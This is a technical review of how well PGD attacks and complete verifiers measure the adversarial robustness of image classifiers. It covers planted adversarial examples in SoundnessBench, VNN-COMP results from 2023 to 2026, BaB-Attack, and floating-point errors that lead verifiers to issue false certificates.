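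On the network with l-infinity training, the linear-region attack found adversarial examples for at least 252 images on which 10,000 runs of PGD had failed. For most of these images, p, the chance that a single PGD run succeeds, is probably below 0.03%. The *MNIST challenge* uses the same network, and there the better attacks give results within half a percentage point of each other in the l-infinity norm. A network can therefore be fairly easy to evaluate in the norm it was trained for and very hard to evaluate in another.

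The PGD runs had only 40 steps, each a quarter of the radius, and smaller steps might have done better. But too few steps can't be the whole explanation, since the Carlini-Wagner attack also left 64.4% with up to 100,000 iterations. On the network with l2 training, PGD with 10,000 restarts beat the linear-region attack by five points.

### Gradients, starting points or the loss

PGD seems to miss adversarial examples mainly because of where it starts, at least for l-infinity attacks on small MNIST networks. The interval attack finds a better starting point and then runs ordinary PGD. On the two images that Wang and colleagues examined, this change was enough to take PGD from failing on every run to succeeding on most. On the leaderboard, the PGD entry with output-diversified starts, which first moves the image to push the network's scores in random directions, did 1.5 points better than PGD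 with 50 uniformly random starts. The leaderboard doesn't list how many runs that entry used, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation.

In these cases, the gradients correctly described the slope at each point, and descent worked once it began in the right place. But a starting point is bad only because the gradients there lead elsewhere, so the explanation based on starting points overlaps with the one based on gradients. An attack can fix the problem by starting somewhere better or by using information from a wider area, and the interval attack does both.

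The choice of loss seems to matter less. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends on all ten class scores, while the Carlini-Wagner loss compares the true class with its strongest rival. Switching between them changed the leaderboard accuracy by only 0.1 points with 50 restarts. With either loss, PGD can still target the wrong rival. Suppose the margin over "4" is 1 at the original image but never falls below 0.2 in the ball, while the margin over "9" is 2 and can fall to −0.1. An attack on the strongest rival will target the 4 and fail. MultiTargeted avoids this by attacking each wrong label separately, and it reduced accuracy by 1.3 points more than PGD with 50 restarts did, though again perhaps with more computation. But targeting the wrong rival can't explain the failures that Carlini and colleagues diagnosed, because each of their runs aimed at a single label.

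The cause of the large l2 gap is much less clear. The linear-region attack starts from different points than PGD, searches without gradient descent and uses no loss function, so we can't tell from its success which of these differences mattered. Running PGD from the same boundary points would be a simple test. If it then found most of the 252 missing examples, the starting points would be the cause here too.

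## Can a network be trained so that PGD misses its adversarial examples?

Tjeng and colleagues suggested that someone could train a network to place many of its adversarial examples at distances close to ε. PGD often fails at those distances, so the network would appear robust when it isn't. Researchers have since trained small networks that have adversarial examples PGD doesn't find even with a thousand restarts. On some of these networks, PGD finds no adversarial examples, although at least half of the inputs are vulnerable.

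### Hiding an adversarial example with one ReLU

A made-up network shows how little this takes. It has 25 inputs and two classes. Measure each input's change as a fraction of ε, so that it runs from −1 to 1, and let t be the sum of the 25 changes. With R for the ReLU, let the margin be

1 + 0.01t − 2R(t − 24)

At the original input, t is 0 and the margin is 1. The ReLU stays off unless nearly every input rises by almost the full allowance. While it is off, the margin shrinks slowly as the inputs fall, so PGD lowers all 25 of them and ends at t = −25, where the margin is 0.75. Raising all 25 by the full allowance gives t = 25 and a margin of −0.75, so the ball contains an adversarial example. PGD reaches it only from starting points with t above 24, which fill about one part in 5 × 10^32 of the ball. The minimum distortion is 98.5% of ε, which is much like the case Tjeng and colleagues had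 in mind.

An exact verifier finds this network's adversarial example without splitting. As with Network A, the relaxed margin is lowest at the adversarial example, which is at t = 25.

### Why researchers plant adversarial examples

The trained networks come from *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which built them to test verifiers, not attacks. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example in its ball. Even if a method is sound in theory, a bug in its implementation can produce false certificates. Such a bug is easy to notice when another tool finds an adversarial example for a certified input, but if no tool can find one, the false certificate looks the same as a correct one.

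This happened in the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. One set of problems used vision transformers, a more complicated type of image network. No participant found an adversarial example for any of them, and the results from the verifier Marabou listed every one as proved robust. These results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

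A better test needs inputs that are certain to have an adversarial example. The example must also be hard to find, because many verifiers run PGD before they attempt a proof, and if PGD finds one, the proof code being tested never runs. Zimmermann and colleagues had also built networks with guaranteed adversarial examples, but their aim was to expose weak attacks, so they had no reason to hide the examples from strong attacks.

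### Planting the examples

Zhou and colleagues trained each network on only 20 points, with random coordinates between −1 and 1 and a random label of 0 or 1. The points have 10, 25 or 75 coordinates, and ε is 0.2 or 0.5. They planted adversarial examples for just ten of the 20 points, so that developers can't assume that every point is vulnerable.

To plant an example, they move each of the 25 coordinates up or down at random by 98% to 100% of ε. This puts the example close to one of the ball's roughly 34 million (2²⁵) corners.

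The training loss is the sum of two parts. One part makes the network misclassify the planted examples. For each of them it is

max(0, true-class score − wrong-class score + 0.01)

which falls to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. The usual cross-entropy loss would keep widening the lead, and Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the planted example more obvious to attacks. (As printed, their formula takes the true-class score at the original point instead of the planted one, which isn't quite the condition for misclassification. But after training, the networks did misclassify all 260 planted examples.)

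The other part is PGD training on all 20 points, with up to 150 steps and 150 restarts. It removes the adversarial examples that PGD can find, while the first part of the loss keeps the planted one in place. The two parts conflict, and training on a new perturbation often undid what the network had learned from older ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the last 300 perturbations of each point and trained on all of them.

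They tested both their additions on networks with one convolutional layer. The table shows how many of the ten planted examples the attacks missed, averaged over five training runs.

| ε | Inputs | Full method | With cross-entropy for the planted examples | With only the latest 1 or 10 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 75 | 10.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
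| 0.5 | 75 | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |

Placing adversarial examples near the edge of the ε-ball is therefore not enough to hide them. The planted examples were there in every column, but few or none stayed hidden without both additions. The counts don't show whether attacks found the rest or the network never learned to misclassify them.

### What the attacks missed

After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked every point with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard package of several attacks. They kept a planted example only if all of these attacks failed, which left 206 of the 260.

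| Type of network | Networks | Planted examples | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, convolutional | 12 | 120 | 106 |
| ReLU, fully connected | 4 | 40 | 31 |
| ReLU, convolutional with average pooling | 4 | 40 | 20 |
| Tanh or sigmoid in place of ReLU | 4 | 40 | 29 |
| Vision transformer | 2 | 20 | 20 |

The convolutional ReLU networks have an ordinary design, with one to three convolutional layers followed by layers of 1,000, 100 and 20 units. On five of the twelve, the attacks missed all ten planted examples and found nothing near the other ten points. The attack-found error on these networks is 0%, but the adversarial error is at least 50%. None of the MNIST or CIFAR-10 tests showed a gap nearly this large. PGD failed a thousand times per point, which suggests that p, the chance that a single run succeeds, is below about 0.3% for most of these points.

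So a small ReLU network of a common design can have a very large gap between its PGD score and its true robustness. These networks don't show how often normal training produces such a gap, because each memorised 20 random points with random labels, its loss explicitly rewarded an adversarial example that PGD doesn't find, and the gap was measured on the training points themselves. Even with planted examples in the loss, PGD training in its usual form hid none of them. The shares that Tjeng and colleagues measured are much better evidence about networks that weren't built to make PGD miss adversarial examples.

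Zhou and colleagues think the planted examples are hard to find because they lie so close to the decision boundary. The average distance from a planted example to the nearest correctly classified point was about 0.00026 on one network with average pooling (ε = 0.5) and about 0.00073 on a vision transformer (ε = 0.2). They didn't report this distance for the plain ReLU networks. The explanation seems incomplete, since even a tiny set of adversarial examples can have a large basin of attraction. PGD training has probably also removed the slopes that would lead PGD to the planted examples.

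### Errors in verifiers

Zhou and colleagues gave the 206 hidden examples to four verifiers, with a limit of 100 seconds per point. None issued a false certificate for a convolutional or fully connected ReLU network without pooling. This is some reason to trust the exact results on MNIST, which come from networks of the same kind, although Tjeng and colleagues used a different verifier.

On other designs, three of the verifiers did issue false certificates:

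- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, two branch-and-bound verifiers that run on GPUs, made errors on two of the networks with average pooling. On one of these, both certified all nine vulnerable points when they split on hidden units. The cause was a shared library, which assumed that neighbouring pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers have fixed the bug.
- The 2023 version of Marabou certified all ten vulnerable points on one tanh network and 19 of 20 on the vision transformers. Its developers suspect the way it interacts with Gurobi's quadratic solver, but nobody has confirmed this.

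The fourth verifier, PyRAT, made no such errors, and neither did the 2024 version of Marabou. Neither could run on the vision transformers, though.

The verifiers rarely found the hidden examples. On the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling, no verifier found more than 4% of them on average for any of the three designs. On the fully connected networks, the best average was 25%. The verifiers left most points unresolved, so anyone who relied on PGD and a verifier limited to 100 seconds would have had no evidence that these points were vulnerable. PGD also misses the adversarial examples of the one-ReLU network, but a verifier can find them.

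Passing this test doesn't rule out smaller bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added errors to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large they had to be before the benchmark exposed them. In one experiment, they shrank the ball and the bounds on the hidden units. A 3% reduction already leaves the planted examples outside the ball, but the first false certificate appeared only at reductions of 26% to 50%. With smaller reductions, the verifiers probably still timed out. In another experiment, they made the verifiers discard a random share of new cases in each round of branch and bound, and the benchmark exposed this only when the share reached 38% to 45%. This makes sense because each split creates two cases, so the list can keep growing unless the verifier discards nearly half of them.

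Other researchers have adapted the method. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to plant examples in l2 balls for networks built from polynomials instead of ReLUs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tests verifiers with a different kind of planted flaw, which depends on how a computer rounds its arithmetic.

### The hidden examples in competition

The α,β-CROWN team has since entered versions of SoundnessBench in VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes that year's version as having a single ReLU network and an adversarial example for every problem. Any certificate was therefore likely due to a bug.

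The 2026 version had 60 problems on two ReLU networks, one of them residual. These are the results that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*:

| Tool | Certificates | Adversarial examples found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
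| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, is the most informative entry about PGD. It runs PGD and then tries an incomplete proof, without branch and bound. Its PGD attack found none of the adversarial examples, while α,β-CROWN found 45, so at least one ordinary PGD attack still missed the planted examples.

Hiding the examples didn't work against the two strongest tools. With an average time limit of 150 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN settled 59 of the 60 problems and Vibecheck settled 53. α,β-CROWN did far better than in the original tests, where it found almost none of the hidden examples in convolutional ReLU networks. But the networks were different, and developers could practise on the 2025 version of the benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team also had an advantage because it had proposed the benchmark. Vibecheck comes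 from a separate team at Stony Brook University, so the 39 hidden examples it found are better evidence that outsiders can find them.

These totals don't show whether better attacks were responsible, because branch and bound can also find an adversarial example after the initial attack fails. The n2v result is ambiguous for a similar reason. The tool found 14 examples and lists PGD among its methods, but it can also compute a network's possible outputs exactly.

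The organisers penalise a tool either for issuing a false certificate or for reporting an adversarial example that fails their check. NeuralSAT's eight penalties and α,β-CROWN's one could be of either kind, so they don't prove that either tool wrongly reported a vulnerable point as safe.

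## How far has branch and bound closed the gap since?

Tjeng and colleagues left 36 images unresolved on their small CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, and 31 on their residual network at 8/255. In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the same two networks with newer tools and settled all but one of these images. Comparing the two studies' totals implies that, on the small network, 35 of the 36 images are robust. On the residual network, 27 of the 31 are vulnerable, 3 are robust and 1 is unresolved.

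Before that, the two networks looked much alike. In both, the share of images without a certificate exceeded the share known to be vulnerable by about a third of a percentage point. But nearly all of this gap came from missing proofs on one network and from missed adversarial examples on the other. Telling the two cases apart required determining whether each image in the gap was vulnerable.

Stronger attacks have since found almost all the vulnerable images that the older PGD attack missed on these networks. That attack, used by Tjeng and colleagues, missed 162 of the 1,071 vulnerable images on the small network. Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack and two stronger versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. One version attacked each wrong label separately, and the other used output-diversified starts. Together, these attacks found all 1,071. On the residual network, they found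 463 vulnerable images and missed at most one, while the older attack had missed more than a hundred. Branch and bound proved that no other images were vulnerable, except possibly the one on the residual network.

### Better bounds on a GPU

The proofs came from α,β-CROWN, the GPU verifier that later won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026. It improves on the two-line bounds described earlier, in which the line below each unstable ReLU has the same slope as the line above. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, so the verifier uses gradient ascent to search for the slopes that give the highest bound on the margin. It can stop at any time because every slope in that range gives a valid bound.

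Network B, the robust one-input network, shows how much this can help. With parallel lines, the lower line for the second ReLU has a slope of 0.1 and the bound on the margin is −1.06. Reducing the slope to 1/35 raises the bound to −0.16. The linear program gives the same bound, but the verifier can compute it without solving one.

This part of the verifier, α-CROWN, comes from *Fast and Complete*. The β part, published in 2021, includes the on/off constraints from each split when computing the bounds, so splitting tightens the bounds without a call to a linear-programming solver. Later versions add inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of ReLU states.

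Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks and then the verifier on all 10,000 test images for eight networks. The table converts their counts to accuracies. "Survives attacks" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that no attack broke. Robust accuracy lies between this share and the certified accuracy.

| Network | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Survives attacks | Certified | Unsettled images |
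|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (MNIST) | 0.3 | 97.94% | 82.18% | 81.71% | 47 |
| B (MNIST) | 0.3 | 96.33% | 73.62% | 67.46% | 616 |
| C (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 65.63% | 48.99% | 47.48% | 151 |
| D (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 68.73% | 52.30% | 49.65% | 265 |
| E (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 74.18% | 53.49% | 44.35% | 914 |
| F (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 63.14% | 21.07% | 9.00% | 1,207 |
| G (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 60.86% | 50.15% | 50.15% | 0 |
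| H (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 27.07% | 22.44% | 22.43% | 1 |

G and H are the two networks from Tjeng and colleagues, who took them from earlier work on certified training. A to E had adversarial training. One of C, D and E combined it with a certified loss, but the paper doesn't say which. The main text groups F with the adversarially trained networks, but the appendix says it had ordinary training, which fits its low robustness better.

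B has the same design as the small convolutional MNIST network in the earlier studies. Xiao and colleagues' MIP runs on a PGD-trained network of this design left 77 of 100 images unresolved at ε = 0.1. Attacks and the verifier together left 616 of 10,000 images unresolved on B at ε = 0.3. The weights and training recipe differ, but the faster bounds probably explain much of such a large change.

The remaining gap on the adversarially trained networks ranges from half a percentage point on A to nine points on E. The attacks missed between 0% and 31% of the vulnerable images on E, depending on how many of the unsettled images are vulnerable.

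### An attack that searches ReLU states

Zhang and colleagues built BaB-Attack for these unsettled images. Like a verifier, it branches on ReLU states. A verifier has to rule out every case, so it usually splits the case with the worst bound first, which produces a wide tree with only a few ReLUs fixed in each case. An attack needs just one adversarial example, so it can abandon most cases and follow a few deep into the tree.

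The attack first collects near-misses, which are images in the ball that the network classifies correctly by only a small margin. It finds the first ones using PGD with output-diversified starts. Running a near-miss through the network gives its pattern of on and off ReLUs. The attack keeps a pool of the near-misses with the smallest margins, each with a different pattern.

One method is a beam search, which follows a limited number of branches at a time. It runs on a GPU and starts from the whole ball. It splits on eight ReLUs at once, which makes 256 cases, and α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound on the margin in each. The search drops any case with a positive bound and samples from the rest, favouring cases with more negative bounds. A case with a bound of −10 is about two and a half times as likely to be drawn as one with a bound of −1. The search then splits each sampled case on eight more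 ReLUs and repeats the process. It can't certify an image because it never returns to the cases it didn't draw, though a version that backtracked could in principle.

Splitting until every ReLU is fixed would take too long, so the attack passes the most promising cases to Gurobi earlier, as smaller MIPs in which the ReLUs already split on are fixed. It also fixes any ReLU that has the same state in every near-miss in the pool. This assumes that adversarial examples resemble near-misses, and if that is wrong, the smaller MIP excludes the adversarial example.

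Another search runs at the same time on the CPU and starts from the near-misses. It takes one near-miss, fixes the ReLUs that have the same state across the pool, and frees the rest. Gurobi then looks for the lowest margin over all states of the free ReLUs. With 20 free, this covers up to a million linear pieces of the network at once, whereas the linear-region attack of Croce and Hein solves one piece at a time. If the result still isn't an adversarial example, it joins the pool as a new near-miss. Running PGD from the near-misses didn't help, because PGD or a stronger attack had already improved them as far as it could.

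### Results on the hard images

The test covered only "hard" images, which the three attacks hadn't broken and α,β-CROWN hadn't certified. Zhang and colleagues ran both BaB-Attack and a plain MIP solver on these images, with eight CPU cores and an hour per image for each method, plus a GPU for BaB-Attack. They gave the MIP solver the verifier's tight bounds on each ReLU, which made it stronger than the one Tjeng and colleagues had used. Zhang and colleagues also tried six other attacks, including AutoAttack with settings that required more computation. The average times exclude images on which the method reached its limit.

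| Network | Hard images | Broken by MIP | Time | Broken by BaB-Attack | Time | Most broken by any other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 20 | 66 s | 20 | 36 s | 4 |
| B | 616 | 20 | 2,210 s | 32 | 167 s | 3 |
| C | 151 | 3 | 989 s | 3 | 55 s | 0 |
| D | 265 | 1 | 867 s | 1 | 96 s | 0 |
| E | 914 | 3 | 1,852 s | 6 | 108 s | 0 |
| F | 1,207 | 9 | 938 s | 26 | 66 s | 1 |

These success rates are for selected images, not a whole test set. On A, BaB-Attack broke 43% of the hard images, but those 20 images lower the network's robust accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The selection also makes PGD and AutoAttack look worse than they are. They score zero because Zhang and colleagues had removed every image that either attack broke, including 1,576 on A.

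The results do establish a minimum for the share of vulnerable images that a strong set of attacks missed. On B, the attacks missed at least 32 of 2,303, or 1.4%, and on A at least 1.3%. On the four CIFAR-10 networks with hard images, the minimum is below 1%. The maximum is much higher, at 21% for B, because BaB-Attack left most of the hard images unsettled, breaking 88 of 3,200 over all six networks.

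The other 3,112 may be mostly robust, but these results are weak evidence of that. Branch-and-bound verifiers also ran out of time on nearly all the adversarial examples that Zhou and colleagues planted in small convolutional networks. On several networks, BaB-Attack reached smaller margins than the other attacks on images that none of them could break. This lowers the upper bound on the true minimum margin but doesn't show whether that minimum is positive or negative.

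Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. On B, the beam search with smaller MIPs broke 6 images. Also fixing the ReLUs on which the pool agreed raised this to 10, while adding the search around near-misses instead raised it to 31. All the parts together broke 32. On A, the beam search accounted for more of the total, 16 of the 20 images. They didn't test the search around near-misses alone, so it is unclear how much the attack on the larger network needed the beam search. Starting from PGD's best failures seems to have helped more than the bounds did.

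### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP is the best source for what verifiers can do now. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, and the time limit for each problem depends on its benchmark, the set of problems it belongs to. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks and eight teams, one of which withdrew. α,β-CROWN came first and NeuralSAT second. That year's version of α,β-CROWN could also discard parts of a case that the bounds had ruled out. Its developers say this cut the running time by more than half on a problem about the stability of neural controllers.

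The 2026 competition had thirteen tools and 3,373 problems in its main track. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 94% of them and Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant over two months, solved 92%. The next two tools, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, solved 79% and 78%.

The oldest benchmark uses the 45 collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues first tested Reluplex. The original running times on its 186 problems ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds, and three tools solved all 186 problems, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47.

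SuperSimple found 38 of those 47 counterexamples, so its PGD attack missed 9, or 19%. This figure isn't comparable with those for MNIST, because the properties concern regions of flight conditions rather than small changes to an image. But it shows that PGD can miss a good share of counterexamples even on networks with only five inputs.

These are the 2026 results on six sets of image-classification problems:

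| Problems | Networks | Time limit | Certificates, α,β-CROWN | Adversarial examples, α,β-CROWN | Adversarial examples, SuperSimple | Unresolved, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 on CIFAR-100 | 2 residual, 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 33 | 40 |
| 200 on TinyImageNet | 1 residual, 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 35 | 23 |
| 200 on CIFAR-10 | 2 vision transformers, about 70,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
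| 180 on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 9 fully connected, 0.6–1.1 million | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 126 | 28 |
| 60 on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | 6 convolutional, certified training | 360 s on average | 27 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| 18 on ImageNet | 1 VGG-16, 138 million | 1,200 s on average | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of colour photographs with 100 and 200 classes, and SVHN consists of photographed house numbers.)

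The last row is less impressive than it seems because some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, and such a small set of possible inputs keeps most ReLUs stable however large the network is. The people who proposed the benchmarks also chose the images, so the shares resolved are not shares of a test set. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they left out images that a quick bound could already certify.

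In most of these sets, PGD found as many adversarial examples as the best verifier, or nearly as many. The CIFAR-100 running times suggest that the verifiers found theirs with a similar attack. α,β-CROWN typically returned an adversarial example in a little over a second, while many of its certificates took around 20 seconds, so the examples probably came from the attack it runs before branching. The counts agree partly because of how the images were chosen. The proposers kept some CIFAR-100 images with adversarial examples, about 18% of the set, to check for false certificates, and they most likely knew of those examples because an attack had found them.

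The vision transformers are a better test of what PGD leaves behind. Their proposers removed every image on which PGD with 1,000 restarts succeeded, along with those that were easy to certify, and set ε to 1/255. α,β-CROWN certified 123 of the 200 images that remained, and no tool found an adversarial example for any of them. At least on these two networks, then, most of PGD's failures seem to have been correct. The other 77 are open. (A tool called ACT reported certificates for all 200, but nothing in the results confirms the extra 77.)

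### Accuracy under certified training

The six convolutional networks in the table come from recent work on certified training. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, trained them with MTL-IBP, which uses a mixture of the loss from an attack and the loss from interval bounds. He then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give his certified accuracies and the number of timeouts but no accuracy under attack. If every image that didn't time out got an answer, counting the timeouts as robust gives the upper bound on robust accuracy in the last column.

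| Network | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Timeouts | Robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
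| TinyImageNet, wide | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

In 2018, the interval-trained networks of Gowal and colleagues had certified accuracies of 50% at a radius of 2/255 and 32% at 8/255. The standard networks here are 16 points better at 2/255 but only 3.5 points better at 8/255.

At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one but a higher upper bound. It may be more robust but harder to verify, or it may be less robust. Resolving the 1,433 images that timed out on the wide network would show which. The sample of 60 problems from all six networks doesn't settle the question, but it weakly suggests that the verifiers are missing proofs rather than adversarial examples, since α,β-CROWN found no more adversarial examples in the sample than SuperSimple did.

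At 8/255, the range is just over a percentage point wide, so the true robust accuracy of those two networks is nearly known. The range is this narrow as much because of the networks as because of the verifier, since certified training favors networks that are easy to verify. If every ReLU were stable across the ball, the margin over each rival class would be linear, so the line-based bounds would be exact and PGD aimed at that class would reach the true minimum from any start. Both parts of the gap would then disappear without better attacks or verifiers. Certified training doesn't take real networks that far, but it pushes them in that direction.

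The number of unsettled images depends heavily on how a network was trained. Networks C, D, E and G from the earlier table have the same layers, dataset and radius, but the number of unsettled images ranges from 0 on G, which had certified training, to 914 on E. E may still be more robust than G, since its robust accuracy is between 44% and 53% and G's is 50.15%. Someone choosing between them by certified accuracy would pick G, partly because its robustness is easier to prove.

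Relusplitter is a set of problems built by rewriting networks so that they compute the same outputs but have more unstable ReLUs. Each rewritten network has exactly the same adversarial examples as the original, so its robust accuracy is the same, but proofs are harder. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 problems, while NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT 94.

Training for easy proofs doesn't always help PGD, though, as the large gaps on Xiao and colleagues' easily verified MNIST networks showed.

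## How exact are exact verification results?

A complete verifier proves facts about an ideal network that computes with real numbers. The network that classifies images rounds at nearly every operation, so it computes a slightly different function. The difference rarely matters, but it can when the lowest margin in the ball is very close to zero, or when someone has designed the network to make its rounding errors large.

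Image classifiers commonly run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. The 64-bit format keeps about sixteen. In both formats, a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In 64-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1 gives 1, but 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ gives 0, because 10¹⁷ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁷.

The verifier also makes errors. MIP solvers usually work in floating point too, and they accept solutions that break a constraint by less than a small tolerance. In the MIP encoding, the inequality y ≤ u · a forces a ReLU's output y to 0 when a = 0. If the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero and u is 10, the output can be as high as 0.0001.

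Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, allowed for an error of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the lowest margins that one MIP verifier computed. In Network A, the vulnerable one-input network, the margin near the adversarial example is 2.8 − 3x, so an error of that size would shift its zero by one millionth. The verifier would still be right about a radius of 0.9 or 1, and could be wrong only for radii within about a millionth of the minimum distortion, 0.9333.

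### Replaying an adversarial example

If the verifier reports an adversarial example that doesn't fool the running network, a replay exposes the mistake in a fraction of a second. The replay runs the real network on the reported image and checks that the network misclassifies it and that it lies in the ball.

A false certificate of robustness is harder to catch than a false adversarial example because it comes with no adversarial image to run through the network, and PGD has already failed to find one for the images that matter here.

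Solvers often put pixels exactly at the edge of the ball, so rounding them to 32 bits for replay can push them slightly outside. Jia and Rinard therefore checked the distance in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Saving the example as an ordinary image file is riskier because it can change each pixel by up to 0.002, which may be enough to undo the misclassification.

### Adversarial examples for certified images

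Jia and Rinard showed that rounding can produce adversarial examples for images that a complete verifier has certified. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, both with the small convolutional architecture of Xiao and colleagues, and verified them with MIPVerify. They then ran the networks with five convolution routines, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. The routines are mathematically equivalent but round differently.

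They dimmed each certified image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. The ball around the dimmed image then contains a point whose margin is barely above zero, and they used the verifier to find it. Next they added random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of pixels, kept those that lowered the computed margin, and repeated this for 1,000 rounds. Such small changes hardly affect the true margin, but the rounding error varies irregularly from one input to the next, so with enough tries it can push the computed margin below zero.

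Testing each routine on 32 images per dataset, 320 cases in all, turned up adversarial examples in 82 cases. One GPU routine, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard first moved every image to the threshold, and they didn't find an adversarial example for any of the original test images. Their result therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's certificates are false.

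Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, kept the original test images and adjusted the radius. They trained an ordinary MNIST network with 100 hidden units and changed each digit in tiny steps until the network classified it differently. Then they used a MIP verifier to check whether the network was robust within exactly that l2 distance. The verifier should have rejected every image, since they already had an adversarial example for each, but it certified 1,531 of 9,671, or 16%.

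Some of those 1,531 certificates may be correct, because Jin and colleagues computed the distances in floating point and some of their examples could lie just outside the ball. They also put every image at the threshold, so the 16% isn't the rate of false certificates at a fixed ε such as 0.1.

### Networks built to mislead a verifier

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network in which rounding makes an enormous difference. One of its ReLUs receives

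10¹⁷ · B − 10¹⁷ + 1

where B is 1 if the top-left pixel is above 0.05 and smaller otherwise. When B is 1, the large terms cancel and the ReLU outputs 1, provided the computer adds the 1 last. The running network does this. The MIP solvers lost the 1 to rounding, so in the verifier's calculations the ReLU was always off.

Zombori and colleagues attached this switch to the small certified MNIST network for which Tjeng and colleagues had reported an exact error of 4.38% at ε = 0.1. When the switch is on, the altered network moves its answer to the next digit, so a 3 becomes a 4. The top-left pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so raising it to just over 0.05 turns the switch on and changes the answer for any image. The adversarial error is therefore 100%, but MIPVerify still reported 4.38%.

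The huge weights are easy to spot, but a version of the switch that spread them over 20 or 50 layers nearly always fooled MIPVerify too. In less thorough tests of the altered MNIST network, three other verifiers also issued false certificates. Neurify certified all 1,000 images, nnenum certified 180 of 980, and RefinePoly certified 33 of 980.

With 40 steps, PGD found adversarial examples for over 30% of the images, which contradicts MIPVerify's adversarial error of 4.38%, so anyone who ran both tools would have noticed the problem. But Zombori and colleagues then changed the switch so that it needed a mixed pattern of dark and brighter pixels in a corner of the image, and PGD's success rate fell back to its level on the original network, below 3%. If an untrusted person supplies the network, agreement between PGD and a verifier may be weak evidence that the network is robust.

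Zombori and colleagues defend against this by changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. The huge terms then no longer cancel, and the remainder is so large that losing the 1 makes no difference. About half the time this turns the switch off permanently; otherwise the switch still works, but the verifier can detect it. On one such network, MIPVerify found adversarial examples for 98.3% of the test images. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks would get around this defence.

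Less extreme changes can also produce false certificates. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested an incomplete certifier for the l2 norm that calculates in exact arithmetic. On three normally trained networks, a PGD search at the usual radii found no adversarial examples for certified test images. Murray then added a large constant, a million in the MNIST network, to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it leaves large rounding errors. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, yet PGD found adversarial examples for 24 of its 9,549 certified images. It also found them for 204 certified images on the altered Fashion-MNIST network and 370 on the altered CIFAR-10 network.

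The result for the normally trained networks is only partly reassuring about complete verifiers. An incomplete certifier usually underestimates the true margin, which leaves slack that can absorb small rounding errors. A complete verifier that computes the exact minimum has no such slack.

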